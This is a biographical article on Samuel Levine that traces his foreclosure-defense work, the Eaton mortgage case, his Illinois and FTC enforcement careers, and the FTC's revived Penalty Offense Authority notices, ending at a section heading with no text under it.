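# Samuel Levine: from foreclosure defense to director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection

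## How did Levine become a consumer-protection lawyer?

Samuel A.A. Levine is an American lawyer who has enforced consumer-protection law for a state, a federal agency and a city. He graduated from Harvard Law School in 2012 and spent about three years in the Illinois Attorney General's office. He then joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), first as a staff attorney in Chicago for two years and then as an adviser to Rohit Chopra, who became a commissioner in May 2018. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP Commissioner*, he directed the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection from 2021 to 2025, held a fellowship at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2025, and has run the department since January 2026. He still held that job on November 17, 2026, when the law firm WilmerHale warned business clients about the department's enforcement in *Don’t Try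 This in New York City*.

### The agency and the law

The FTC enforces US competition and consumer protection law. Up to five commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, lead the agency and vote on whether to sue a company or adopt a rule. The Bureau of Consumer Protection is the staff division that investigates companies and drafts the consumer cases and rules the commissioners vote on. Its director therefore has a great deal of influence over what reaches a vote but cannot vote. Levine worked under Chopra as an attorney advisor, a job on the personal staff of a single commissioner.

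In *Even my most stressful days are deeply fulfilling*, an interview with Harvard Law School, Levine, then director, listed the bureau's tools as lawsuits, rules, market studies and consumer education. The bureau's subjects range from privacy and advertising to small business financing and algorithmic decision-making, according to *Samuel Levine*, the FTC's biography of him.

Most of the bureau's cases rest on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive when a claim or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the customer's decision. A practice is unfair, even if it involves no false statement, when it causes substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to them or to competition.

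States have similar laws, which their attorneys general enforce. The Illinois Consumer Fraud Act lets the attorney general sue in the state's name for an injunction, restitution to customers and the loss of a business license. A court can add a civil penalty of up to $50,000, or up to $50,000 for each violation if the company intended to defraud. Illinois lawyers argue unfairness under an older three-part test: whether the conduct offends public policy, whether it is immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous, and whether it substantially injures consumers. Since 2010 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Act has also let state attorneys general sue over unfair, deceptive or abusive financial products.

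### Knocking on doors in Boston

Levine was a founding member of the Roosevelt Network chapter at Washington University in St. Louis, part of a student policy organization, according to *How NYC Policymakers Are Becoming More Responsive to the People* (Wilkins, 2026), an interview by a former FTC colleague. Before law school, he tutored and led an after-school program for City Year Chicago, according to the University of Michigan's *Samuel Levine*. He started at Harvard in 2009, during the financial crisis, and joined Project No One Leaves, a group whose law students visited homes in foreclosure.

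In 2011 a reporter joined one of these trips for The Nation's *Fighting Foreclosure in Boston*. Levine, then 24, drove two classmates to Mattapan, a working-class neighborhood, with a list of 24 recently foreclosed properties from a local realty journal. They skipped houses with boarded-up windows or weeks of uncollected mail and knocked at the rest. When someone answered, they explained foreclosure rights, warned about scammers who promise a rescue for a few thousand dollars, and offered free legal help. They left a red plastic bag of leaflets on the doorknob if nobody was home.

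At one house on Thetford Avenue, the tenant did not know the house was in foreclosure. The owner, a Boston police officer, came over from next door, and four days later he attended the weekly meeting of City Life/Vida Urbana, a community organizing group. He had refinanced until he owed $470,000 on a house worth $560,000 at its peak. Then the introductory rate ended, his monthly payment rose from $2,800 to $4,000, and the house lost half its value, so he could not refinance again.

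The canvass was meant to get people to that meeting. Organizers there ran protests and eviction blockades, while the students contested evictions in Housing Court. Boston Community Capital, a community lender, tried to buy foreclosed houses from the banks and sell them back to their former owners on fixed-rate loans. The resale price was just above market value and 25 percent more than the lender had paid. It had bought 55 properties since May 2010. David Grossman directed the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, the clinic that supplied the lawyers. He did not think he could stop foreclosures, but he told The Nation that he could change the banks' calculation of whether an eviction was worth the trouble.

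Levine joined the clinic in his second year and became president of its Foreclosure Task Force. In the interview with Wilkins, he recalled Housing Court as a "rubber stamp" for evictions and said the experience left him cynical about the legal system. He described law as one tool among several, including organizing. He gave the interview as a city official with a political program to explain, so hindsight may have influenced his account, but the reporting from 2011 describes the same mix of organizing and litigation.

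### *Eaton v. Federal National Mortgage Association*

A home loan in Massachusetts consists of two documents. The promissory note is the borrower's promise to repay. The mortgage gives its holder legal title to the house as security until the borrower has repaid the loan. When lenders sell notes, the note and the mortgage can end up with different owners. Massachusetts allows a foreclosure sale without a judge's prior approval if the mortgage contains a "power of sale" and the seller strictly follows the statutes. Can a company that holds the mortgage but not the note legally sell the house?

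Henrietta Eaton's case raised this issue. According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's 2012 decision in *Henrietta Eaton vs. Federal National Mortgage Association & another*, Eaton refinanced her Boston home on September 12, 2007, with a $145,000 note payable to BankUnited. The mortgage she signed that day named a different mortgagee, Mortgage Electronic Registration Systems (MERS), a company that tracks loans electronically so that its members can trade them without publicly recording each transfer. In April 2009 MERS assigned the mortgage to Green Tree Servicing. BankUnited had endorsed the note without naming a new payee, and the court record did not establish who held it when Eaton missed payments and Green Tree foreclosed later that year. Green Tree made the highest bid at its own auction in November and transferred the bid to the Federal National Mortgage Association, the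 mortgage company called Fannie Mae. In January 2010 Fannie Mae went to Housing Court to evict her.

Eaton had become a client of the clinic after students from Project No One Leaves knocked on her door, Harvard Law School reported. She argued in her defense that the sale was void because Green Tree had not held the note. The Housing Court paused the eviction so that she could sue in Superior Court. There, the defendants conceded that Green Tree had not held the note, but only for the purposes of a preliminary injunction. The judge ruled that Eaton would probably win and blocked the eviction. The defendants appealed, and in August 2011 the Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest, took the case before the intermediate appeals court had decided it.

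That left a team of five students two weeks to write and file the brief, supervised by Grossman and his deputy, Esme Caramello. Levine then had ten more days to prepare his argument, and he rehearsed it at least ten times. On October 3, 2011, he argued the case under a court rule that lets third-year law students appear.

Vetstein (2011), a real-estate lawyer who watched the argument, wrote in *SJC Looks At Roles Of Mortgage Servicers and MERS* that Levine "did OK" overall. Levine stuck to the old precedents, but at times fell back on prepared remarks when the justices wanted something more specific. Two justices seemed impatient with the fact that Eaton had not paid. In the most important exchange, Justice Gants asked what was wrong with an agent acting for the owner of the debt. Levine answered that an agent could collect payments, but only the principal could foreclose.

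On June 22, 2012, the court unanimously agreed with him on the basic point but not on that one. Massachusetts statutes give the power of sale to the "mortgagee", which the defendants read to mean whoever held the mortgage. The justices found the word ambiguous. Because related sections of the same chapter use "mortgagee" and "holder of a mortgage note" interchangeably, and a mortgage exists only to secure a debt, they read "mortgagee" as someone who holds the mortgage and either holds the note or acts for the note holder. They added that nothing in the statutes ruled out ordinary agency, so the foreclosing company did not need to possess the note.

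The rule applied only when the notice of sale went out after the decision. No earlier case had directly settled the question, and lawyers who certify titles had assumed in good faith that holding the mortgage was enough to foreclose. A retroactive rule would have cast doubt on the title to every house with a past foreclosure, and registry records could not have resolved that doubt because Massachusetts had never required notes to be recorded.

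The court did apply the rule to Eaton herself, because she had argued for it, but she still lost her injunction. She had alleged only "on information and belief" that Green Tree had no authority from the note's owner, which is not enough to support an injunction. The justices sent the case back so she could look for evidence and request an injunction again.

The University of Michigan credits the case with expanding protections for homeowners. Vetstein (2012), in *Averting The Apocalypse*, judged it a win for lenders on the day the decision came out. Both views are defensible. Homeowners facing later foreclosures gained a new ground for challenging them, while lenders kept their past foreclosures and could easily comply in future, since the loan servicer only needed authority from the note's owner.

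Oetheimer and Tillotson (2012), two lawyers who had taken part in briefs for mortgage bankers and for title lawyers, objected even to that in *Eaton v. Federal National Mortgage Association*. They argued that the ruling added work and delay without addressing the reason people lose their homes. Eaton never disputed that she was behind on the loan, and she would still have lost the house if Green Tree had held the note. The two lawyers knew of no pattern of foreclosures on borrowers who were not in default, and of nobody who had paid twice because different parties held the two documents. The legislature moved quickly to limit the uncertainty. From November 1, 2012, a creditor foreclosing on a small residential property had to certify that it met the *Eaton* test, and a later buyer could rely on the certificate.

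Their point about double payment is strong because it answers a worry that a justice had raised at the argument. Their point about burden is weaker because, in a state where no judge reviews a foreclosure sale beforehand, the statutory conditions provide most of a borrower's protection. The extra cost to lenders also gave the clinic leverage, which Grossman's students used to get banks to settle. *Eaton, Title and Foreclosure*, another article in the Boston Bar Journal, blamed the court's foreclosure rulings on lenders' reckless loans and careless paperwork.

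### From Harvard to the Illinois Attorney General

In April 2012, before the ruling, Harvard's law students gave Levine the Gary Bellow Public Service Award, which goes each year to one student and one graduate. Harvard Law School cited the *Eaton* argument, a website Levine had built to help foreclosure-defense lawyers across the state, and new court forms for people without a lawyer. In the same announcement, the school said he would join the Illinois Attorney General's Consumer Protection Division to continue working against predatory lending and foreclosure.

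He also clerked for Milton Shadur, a federal trial judge in Chicago. His official biographies don't give dates for the clerkship. He spent three years at his Illinois job and two at the FTC's Chicago office, which leaves about one year free between his graduation and Chopra's arrival at the FTC in May 2018. The clerkship could have come before or after the Illinois job.

In Illinois, Levine worked mainly on for-profit colleges. Court records show that he worked on a lawsuit the state had filed in 2012, before he arrived, against Westwood College, a Colorado-based chain with four Illinois campuses. The Illinois Attorney General's *Plaintiff’s Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief*, filed in September 2014, lists him as one of five assistant attorneys general below their supervisors. Legal Newsline's *Ill. AG’s lawsuit against Westwood College will continue in federal court*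 reports that the federal court also listed him among the state's lawyers. He was a junior member of a large team, and neither record shows which parts of the case he handled.

The state's allegations concerned Westwood's criminal justice degree, a three-year program that cost more than $75,000 by 2014. Westwood advertised careers in policing and corrections. According to the state, 3.8 percent of graduates became sworn officers or correctional officers, 18 percent became security guards and 8.9 percent worked in retail. The college lacked regional accreditation, so its graduates could not apply to the Illinois State Police or, until 2010, to the Chicago police. Recruiters earned bonuses for enrolling students, and Westwood trained them to prepare applicants for skeptical friends and relatives, whom its materials called "dream-killers". Some applicants saw only the price of one term and did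 not learn that Westwood had five terms a year.

The lending claims were the more novel part of the case. Students whose federal aid fell short could borrow from Westwood itself at up to 18 percent interest, and more than half of these contracts with Illinois criminal justice students ended in default. The state argued that Westwood made loans it expected to go bad because a federal rule required for-profit colleges to get at least 10 percent of their revenue from non-federal sources. Westwood counted receipts from its own loans toward that share, which let it draw more federal money. The loans also kept students enrolled, so Westwood continued to receive their federal aid.

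The state wanted its own courts to decide the open question of whether lending without regard to a borrower's ability to repay is "unfair" under the Illinois act. On September 4, 2014, Judge Ronald Guzman kept the whole case in federal court. He also refused to dismiss the federal claims and held that a state attorney general could bring them without direction from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

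The case was settled before any court decided the merits. In November 2015, Westwood agreed to forgive $15 million it had lent to students who enrolled as far back as 2004 (Knowles and Pistone, 2015, *Westwood College to forgive $15M in loans to criminal justice students*). The deal did not affect their federal loans. The state permanently dropped its claims, and Westwood stressed that there was no judgment against it. Levine may have left the office by then, and the accounts of the agreement don't mention him.

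Westwood stopped enrolling new students that same month. Steve Gunderson, who led the industry's trade association, told Inside Higher Ed that critics of the sector were fighting an "ideological war" against private education. Elizabeth Baylor, a former investigator for a Senate inquiry into for-profit colleges, was on the state's side but objected that lawsuits come late and recover little. She pointed out that Westwood had made $33 million in profit in 2009 alone, and thought it better to change the rules and incentives beforehand.

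Levine also took part in negotiations over a federal student-loan rule. In June 2014 President Obama ordered the Department of Education to open Pay As You Earn, a plan that capped student-loan payments at 10 percent of discretionary income, to about 5 million more borrowers. The department used negotiated rulemaking, in which representatives of affected groups try to agree on a draft before the government publishes a proposal. The department's *Title IV Loans Negotiated Rulemaking Committee 2015* (2015) lists Levine as the primary negotiator for state attorneys general and other state officials, alongside negotiators for students, colleges, lenders and loan servicers.

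The hardest question was when to forgive the remaining debt. The department first proposed forgiveness after 20 years for people who had borrowed $57,500 or less and after 25 years for everyone else, so borrowing one more dollar could add five years of payments. According to *REPAYE Neg-Reg Achieves Consensus*, a report from NAICU, the association of private nonprofit colleges, the negotiators reached a last-minute compromise to replace the dollar threshold. Borrowers with only undergraduate loans would qualify after 20 years, however much they owed. The department then proposed the new plan, Revised Pay As You Earn, as a federal rule. Levine held a seat on the committee that agreed to the draft, but the published accounts do not credit the compromise to any single negotiator.

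## What did he do at the FTC before he led the bureau?

Levine joined the FTC in 2016 as a staff attorney in its Midwest Regional Office in Chicago. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Samuel Levine on the FTC and Man Controlling Trade*, he recalled continuing to work on student debt there and taking on some privacy cases. The case with the fullest public record began on January 10, 2017, when the FTC sued Credit Bureau Center, an online seller of credit monitoring, along with its owner, Michael Brown, and two men who marketed for him. Levine and a colleague, Guy Ward, appear as the FTC's lawyers in the captions of the Northern District of Illinois' *F.T.C. v. Credit Bureau Center, LLC* (2017) and *F.T.C. v. Credit Bureau Center, LLC* (2018), the second of which the judge signed on June 26, 2018. The captions do not show how the two lawyers divided the work.

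### "Free" credit reports

Chief Judge Sykes (2023) described the scheme in *Federal Trade Commission v. Credit Bureau Center, LLC*. In January 2014 Brown hired Danny Pierce to bring visitors to websites such as eFreeScore.com, and Pierce later brought in Andrew Lloyd. Lloyd advertised on Craigslist cheap rental homes that he did not have. He posed as the landlord and sent would-be tenants to Brown's websites for a free credit report. Ordering the report also enrolled them in a $29.94-a-month subscription. The small print mentioned a "membership" without saying what it was for, and customers learned from a later letter that it was credit monitoring. Pierce and Lloyd referred more than 2.7 million people, which brought in about $6.8 million. Brown refused to give refunds, and credit-card companies canceled more than 10,000 of his charges.

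Lawyers call this kind of offer a "negative option" because the seller treats the customer's silence as consent. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) forbids it online unless the seller clearly discloses all the important terms before taking billing details. In June 2018 Judge Matthew Kennelly ruled against Brown without a trial, issued a permanent injunction and ordered him to pay $5,260,671.36. That was the revenue from Pierce's referrals minus refunds, canceled charges and a settlement that Pierce and Lloyd had paid.

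### Section 13(b) goes to the Supreme Court

The FTC had requested the money under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it go straight to federal court for an injunction. The section does not mention money, but for decades courts had read it to allow equitable monetary relief, an order to repay what a company wrongly took without any added penalty. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, had accepted that reading in 1989.

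In August 2019 the court reversed its earlier position, upholding the finding against Brown and the injunction but rejecting the award. The Congressional Research Service's *Will the FTC Need to Rethink Its Enforcement Playbook (Part II)* (2020) explains the court's reasoning. Section 13(b) applies when a company is breaking the law or is about to. Restitution makes up for the past, so it would be odd if repayment depended on whether the violation was still going on. Other parts of the FTC Act authorize refunds, but only after the defendant has had fair notice through a rule or an earlier order. Those conditions would be nearly pointless if the FTC could get the same money under Section 13(b) without meeting them.

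Eight other federal appeals courts disagreed with this reading. So did Chief Judge Diane Wood, who wrote for three judges when the Seventh Circuit declined to rehear the case. She argued that an injunction is an order to do or not do something, which can include giving money back. Levine had apparently left the case by then, since the caption of the Seventh Circuit's *Fed. Trade Comm'n v. Credit Bureau Ctr., LLC* (2019) lists Ward and two lawyers from Washington but not him.

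In July 2020 the Supreme Court agreed to decide the question and joined Brown's case to one from the Ninth Circuit, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. It separated the cases that November and heard only *AMG*. On April 22, 2021, all nine justices held that Section 13(b) does not authorize restitution or disgorgement (the surrender of illegal gains), according to SCOTUSblog's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission*.

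The FTC had another way to get Brown's money. Section 19 of the FTC Act allows refunds when a company breaks an FTC rule, and a violation of ROSCA counts as a rule violation. The FTC made this argument the day the case returned to Judge Kennelly, who restored the full award in September 2021. The Seventh Circuit upheld it in August 2023, removing only a sentence that would have sent leftover money to the Treasury, because Section 19 is limited to compensating customers. Brown asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, the government opposed the request in the FTC's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2024), and the lawsuit ended in June 2024.

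That November, almost eight years after the complaint, the FTC sent nearly $1.9 million to 42,849 customers. They received an average of about $44, less than the price of two months of the subscription. Levine, by then director, used the announcement to urge Congress to restore the FTC's power to recover money. The case supports his argument, since the refunds depended on a law specific to online subscriptions. To recover money from a company that has broken only Section 5's general ban on deception, the FTC must first complete an administrative case against it, then go to court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

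### On Rohit Chopra's staff

Levine probably moved to Washington in the second half of 2018, since the June caption still lists him in Chicago and he began his two years there in 2016. He may have left a little earlier, because a caption can be out of date. By October 2020 he was an attorney advisor.

Levine and Chopra already knew each other. In a February 2021 call, Levine said they had met eight years earlier through their work on for-profit colleges (The Capitol Forum, *Transcript of Conference Call to Discuss Law Review Article*, 2021). Chopra was then the student loan ombudsman at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), and Levine was working for the Illinois Attorney General.

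As a commissioner, Chopra campaigned against settlements in which a company paid nothing and admitted nothing. One was the FTC's 2019 settlement with Sunday Riley, a cosmetics brand. The FTC alleged that the company's chief executive had told employees to write fake reviews and explained how to avoid detection, in a scheme that lasted about two years. The company settled by promising not to do it again, and Chopra objected in a joint statement with Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter.

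Levine advised Chopra on cases, rules and hearings, but an adviser's work usually comes out under the commissioner's name. In a later article, Chopra and Levine said "we" had written one such document, a comment Chopra filed in May 2020 urging the Department of Transportation not to adopt the FTC's narrow definition of an unfair practice. In *Farewell Remarks as Prepared for Delivery*, Levine (2025) credited Chopra with teaching him to use every tool the agency had, especially those that "may need dusting off".

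On October 29, 2020, Chopra and Levine released *The Case for Resurrecting the FTC Act's Penalty Offense Authority*, an article about one such tool. Levine had helped win a repayment order that was then in doubt. He and Chopra argued that the FTC relied too much on such orders, even if the Supreme Court let it keep seeking them. The University of Pennsylvania Law Review published a version revised after *AMG* in 2021.

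### How the FTC lost its habit of punishing

By their account, the FTC had faced the same complaint half a century earlier. In the late 1960s it mostly ordered companies to stop the conduct and let them keep the money they had made from it. Robert Pitofsky, a future chairman, called these orders "scandalously weak". Congress responded in 1975 with a law that confirmed the FTC's power to write rules and gave it new ways to seek refunds and civil penalties, which are fines paid to the government.

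James C. Miller III became FTC chairman in 1981, after a backlash against the agency's attempt to restrict advertising to children. He believed that markets mostly correct themselves and supported deep cuts. The staff fell from 1,719 in 1980 to 894 in 1989. The agency shifted from pursuing large companies to pursuing small frauds, and from seeking penalties to using Section 13(b), and it continued this approach long after he left. In 2018, by Chopra and Levine's count, almost 88 percent of its consumer cases used either Section 13(b) or the FTC's own administrative court, and none of the administrative cases recovered any money.

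Their best evidence that this mattered comes from subprime lending. State attorneys general won predatory-lending settlements of up to $484 million from Household Finance in 2002 and $325 million from Ameriquest in 2006. The FTC's 2007 suit against Ameriquest was for breaking do-not-call rules. Congress later took away much of the FTC's authority over finance. This history was written by advocates and doesn't estimate how much harm a bolder FTC would have prevented, but the state cases show that enforcers could have acted on the loans at the time.

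The article cites and rejects a competing view from J. Howard Beales and Timothy Muris, who argued in 2013 that Section 13(b) was meant for outright fraud. They said that using it to take money from legitimate national advertisers was legally wrong and put the fraud program at risk.

### Why repayment deters weakly

Levine explained the problem on the 2021 call with an example. If a company takes $100 from customers, the most the FTC can recover under Section 13(b) is $100. He added that the FTC never catches the vast majority of violations, though he gave no figure.

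Suppose the FTC catches one in ten companies that cheat, and each company gains $100 by cheating. If a company that gets caught only has to pay back the $100, the expected cost of cheating is $10 and the expected profit is $90. To remove that profit, the company that gets caught would have to pay $1,000. In general, the payment has to be at least the gain divided by the chance of detection.

Civil penalties make such a payment possible. In February 2021 the maximum was about $43,000 per violation. If a court added the full amount to the $100 repayment, the expected cost of one violation would rise from $10 to $4,310. Cheating would then lose money on average unless the chance of detection fell below about 1 in 430. Courts can order far less than the maximum, and the example leaves out legal fees and damage to reputation, which deter companies even without a penalty.

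Refunds also don't cover losses beyond what customers paid the company. A student misled about job prospects may lose years as well as tuition, and may end up with ruined credit. The University of Phoenix settled with the FTC in 2019 for $191 million, then a record for a case of this kind, but about 147,000 students received refunds averaging $340, while a year's tuition there cost between $7,400 and $19,400. In privacy cases there may be nothing to refund because the service was free. The FTC settled its first privacy cases against Google and Facebook for $0.

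Google and Facebook also fit the argument poorly. After they settled, any violation of their orders could bring civil penalties, yet the FTC later accused both of violations. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012, which the FTC estimated was more than five times what the company had gained. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019. The threat of a penalty doesn't deter a company by itself if the company expects to be able to afford it. Chopra and Levine concluded that the FTC needed to reconsider how it sets penalties.

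### From an old order to a new penalty

A company that breaks Section 5 for the first time usually faces no penalty. The Penalty Offense Authority, Section 5(m)(1)(B) of the FTC Act, is an exception that dates from the 1975 law.

It starts with a case against somebody else, which the FTC brings in its administrative court. The commissioners then issue a final order finding that a particular practice is unfair or deceptive. A settlement doesn't count. In 1988 a federal appeals court also ruled that the order must specifically call the practice unfair or deceptive.

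The FTC then writes to other companies in the industry, enclosing the order and a synopsis. The law requires "actual knowledge" that the FTC has condemned the practice, and a letter, though not required, is the easiest way to prove it. If a company that knows about the order engages in the practice anyway, the FTC can refer the case to the Justice Department. If the department doesn't act within 45 days, the FTC can sue on its own.

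The judge sets the penalty by weighing the company's culpability, past conduct and ability to pay, among other factors. The FTC does not have to calculate what customers lost. Chopra and Levine considered this a major advantage because well-funded defendants hire experts to argue that the loss was small.

The FTC tried the approach on dozens of businesses in 1976 and had notified more than 2,000 within five years, according to internal records that Chopra and Levine reviewed. Patricia Bailey, a Republican commissioner, told Congress in 1982 that the approach had produced "a high level of voluntary compliance achieved quickly and at a low cost".

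The only example from the decade before the article involved textiles. In 2009 the FTC ordered several sellers to stop describing rayon as bamboo, without making them pay. The next year it sent warning letters to 78 retailers, and in 2013 four national chains paid $1.26 million in total. Levine said people inside the agency saw much better compliance afterward, but he offered no measurements. The sum was small for companies of that size, so if the letters worked, it was probably mainly because they told retailers exactly what to stop doing.

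### Five proposed uses

Chopra and Levine looked for practices that an FTC order had already condemned but no rule prohibited. They looked in markets where the agency could notify the main companies and where its usual cases did too little to deter violations. They proposed five uses.

The first was for-profit colleges. A 1959 order against Northwest Air College had found it deceptive to make false claims about graduates' earnings, accreditation, selectivity or the urgency of enrolling. The FTC had sued DeVry's parent company over job claims in 1980 and DeVry itself over similar claims in 2016. The article treats this as proof that bringing one case at a time was not working.

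They also wanted to warn companies that recruit workers with false promises of income. In multilevel marketing, participants earn money by selling products and recruiting other sellers. Proving that such a company lied about earnings is much simpler than proving that it is an illegal pyramid scheme, which can take years, and the FTC had already condemned false earnings claims in a 1975 order against Koscot Interplanetary. For gig work, they pointed to a 1976 order against Encyclopedia Britannica, which had misled recruits about the job and the pay.

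The precedent for fake reviews and undisclosed payments to influencers was *Cliffdale Associates*, a 1984 order against presenting endorsements as independent when they came from people connected to the seller. It closely matched the Sunday Riley case. One study they cited found that an extra star on Yelp raised a restaurant's revenue by 5 to 9 percent, so a company can gain a lot from fake reviews if it is never caught.

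Under the privacy proposal, companies that lied about their use of data would face a penalty for the first offense. The proposal relied on a 1975 order against Beneficial Corporation, which had used customers' tax information for marketing without their consent, and a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica for misrepresenting what data its app collected.

The fifth proposal, on targeted advertising, was the most speculative. The Fair Credit Reporting Act restricts the use of "consumer reports", and in the 1990s the FTC found that the credit bureau TransUnion could not use them for targeted marketing. Chopra and Levine suggested that some profiles built by social media platforms might also be consumer reports. They admitted that the FTC would first need to learn how the platforms used the profiles. If they were right, the maximum penalty per violation would rise from $4,063 under the credit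 law to $43,280.

### Fair notice and old precedents

Business lawyers doubted that an order against one company could fairly warn another. *The "Un-Sprung Bear Trap"*, the law firm Kelley Drye's response to the paper, pointed out that FTC decisions "are not written like a rule". They settle disputes about particular, often complicated facts. A later defendant will say that its conduct was different, and the old decision may contain no general statement of what is forbidden.

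On the call, Levine answered that companies keep three defenses. A company can argue that it did not know about the FTC's finding, that its conduct differs from the conduct in the earlier case, or that the FTC was wrong to condemn the practice. If it makes the third argument, the court considers the question afresh. Levine called these protections unusually strong.

They answer much of the fairness objection, but they weaken the claim that the tool is fast and carries less legal risk. A determined company could make the FTC defend a 1959 decision and then prove that it covers an online college today. Few courts had interpreted the provision, so nobody could say how often the FTC would win. The approach works best when a company receives the letter, recognizes its own advertising in it, and changes the ads without a lawsuit.

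A listener asked whether orders from decades ago were too old. Levine replied that a court had already allowed the FTC to use orders from before 1975. A federal court in Colorado did so in a 1983 case against Sears. He agreed that some orders no longer fit the modern economy and that the FTC should choose carefully. But he called the deceptions in the article "evergreen", since a lie about job placement is the same lie online as it was on paper. That argument is persuasive for colleges and fake reviews, but much less so for targeted advertising, where it is unsettled whether the old finding covers the new business.

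In a report for the incoming Biden administration, the American Bar Association's antitrust section had also warned that the authority could be too punitive. By Levine's account, the report defended no-money orders, called on Congress to narrow Section 13(b) further, and accepted penalties only for clear violations. He agreed with the last point but thought the rest was "the exact wrong direction".

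Another listener asked why the FTC didn't just write rules, which would also have dealt with Kelley Drye's complaint about notice. Levine wanted the agency to use both rules and the Penalty Offense Authority. He favored "restatement" rules, which turn established precedent into a rule and add penalties without new duties, such as the FTC's proposed rule against false "Made in USA" labels. He told listeners that he expected the agency to start using the Penalty Offense Authority, and in October 2021, when he was running the bureau, the FTC began sending the notices.

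## What did he do as director, and how did his term end?

In June 2021 President Biden made Lina Khan, an antitrust scholar, chair of the FTC. Levine became acting director of the Bureau of Consumer Protection that month, and Khan appointed him permanently on September 28. All five commissioners, two of them Republicans, approved the appointment, according to the FTC.

Levine told Corporate Crime Reporter in 2024 that the bureau had about 440 people, fewer than 50 of them in its privacy unit, and responsibility for nearly the whole economy. The director decides what the staff work on, which settlements to recommend and which draft rules to send to the commissioners for a vote. Penalty notices also required a vote. Khan set the agenda and career staff did most of the drafting, so Levine shares credit and blame with them for what follows. In the text of his farewell speech, he put "my" in quotation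 marks before "accomplishments" and thanked the staff.

Levine's own influence is easiest to see in the bureau's readiness to sue. In June 2023 the FTC sued Amazon, alleging that it tricked people into Prime subscriptions and made them hard to cancel. Amazon complained that the suit came without notice, in the middle of talks with FTC staff. When Swift (2023) asked about such suits in *FTC consumer protection chief Levine sees 'paradigm shift' in US privacy enforcement*, Levine said he preferred to settle but could not negotiate a fair settlement with a company that was withholding documents.

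### The penalty notices

On October 6, 2021, the FTC revived the Penalty Offense Authority, its long-neglected power to seek fines from companies that knowingly use practices it has already condemned in a case against another company. It sent notices to 70 for-profit colleges and vocational schools. The Capitol Forum's *Higher Education Policy* (2021) reported that the agency chose them using federal data on revenue and enrollment. At a press conference with Chopra that day, Levine called the notices "a significant turning point" in how the FTC deters and punishes harmful practices.

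A week later, the FTC sent a notice about fake reviews and other deceptive endorsements to more than 700 large advertisers, retailers and ad agencies (FTC, 2021). On October 26 it wrote to more than 1,100 businesses that pitch ways to make money, including multilevel marketers, gig companies and investment coaches. In the notices, the agency warned of penalties of up to $43,792 per violation, and it said that receiving one did not imply wrongdoing. The commissioners approved all three mailings 5-0. In April 2023 the FTC sent another mailing, about unsupported product claims, to almost 700 companies.

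Even allowing for overlap between the lists, that is more than the about 2,000 businesses the FTC had notified in the first five years of the 1970s program. By 2024 the FTC had also issued a notice on the misuse of information collected in confidence, so it had issued notices for four of the five uses that Levine and Chopra had proposed. The exception was targeted advertising, their most speculative idea.

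Moore and van Laack (2021), in *The FTC Resurrects Its Penalty Offense Authority in a Big Way*, noted the unanimous votes and wondered whether votes to seek actual penalties would be unanimous too. The vote on the first penalty under the money-making notice was 4-0, according to the FTC. In that case, in January 2023, WealthPress, which sold stock-trading advice with claims such as a potential $24,840 a week, agreed to refund more than $1.2 million and pay a $500,000 penalty.

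The WealthPress case is weaker evidence for the authority because the company had also allegedly violated ROSCA, the online subscription law, which allows penalties without any notice. The penalty was also modest by the standard Levine had set as an adviser. Under that standard, the total payment must at least equal the gain divided by the chance of getting caught. If WealthPress had gained only the $1.2 million it refunded, its total payment of $1.7 million would have removed the expected profit only if the chance of getting caught was above about 70 percent. The refund later came to about $60 for each of 19,857 customers, although the company had charged hundreds or thousands of dollars for its services.

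Lyft's case was a clearer test of the notice, because its $2.1 million penalty in October 2024 was based on the notice alone. According to the FTC, Lyft advertised pay of up to $33 an hour in Atlanta and $43 in Los Angeles, but those figures included tips and reflected what the top fifth of drivers earned. Lyft also guaranteed $975 for 45 rides in a weekend. Many drivers thought this was a bonus on top of their fares, but Lyft paid only the difference between their fares and the guarantee. A driver who earned $900 from 45 rides would have received another $75. The FTC alleged that Lyft kept making deceptive claims after it received the notice.

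The commissioners split 3-2 on the Lyft settlement. Ferguson (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, agreed that the guarantee was deceptive but defended the hourly ads. He argued that "up to" means a ceiling, and that a figure one driver in five reaches is useful to someone who plans to work hard. For years the FTC had accepted such claims if an "appreciable number" of customers got the promised result. In a 2012 press release based on a survey about window advertisements, it began to expect that customers would be likely to get it.

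Holyoak (2024), the other Republican, objected to the penalty in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*. The notice summarized orders from 1941 to 1980 about other products, and she did not think a company could learn from them that its own ads were illegal. She called the practice "in effect a cross-market rulemaking", done without the hearings and economic analysis that Congress requires for a rule. She added that voting to send a notice did not commit her to penalizing everyone who received it. Khan replied that Holyoak was adding requirements that the law does not contain.

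Holyoak's objection is strong for the hourly ads, because if the FTC changed its mind about "up to" claims in 2012, Lyft could hardly have learned the new standard from a 1980 order. The objection is weaker for the guarantee, which even Ferguson thought misleading and which thousands of drivers had complained about. Lyft settled, so no judge ruled on either point. Holyoak had voted for three other settlements that relied partly on notices, because each also involved a rule or statute that allowed the FTC to get money.

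The college campaign ran into a different obstacle, the nonprofit status of some schools. At the 2021 press conference, Levine had warned that schools that converted from for-profit to nonprofit might also face enforcement if the FTC could establish jurisdiction over them. In 2023 the FTC sued Grand Canyon Education, a company that provides services to Grand Canyon University, and its chief executive. The agency voted 3-0 in August 2025 to drop the case. *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, Holyoak and Meador, 2025) cited two losses on motions to dismiss and the IRS's confirmation that the university was properly claiming nonprofit status.

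### The junk-fee rule

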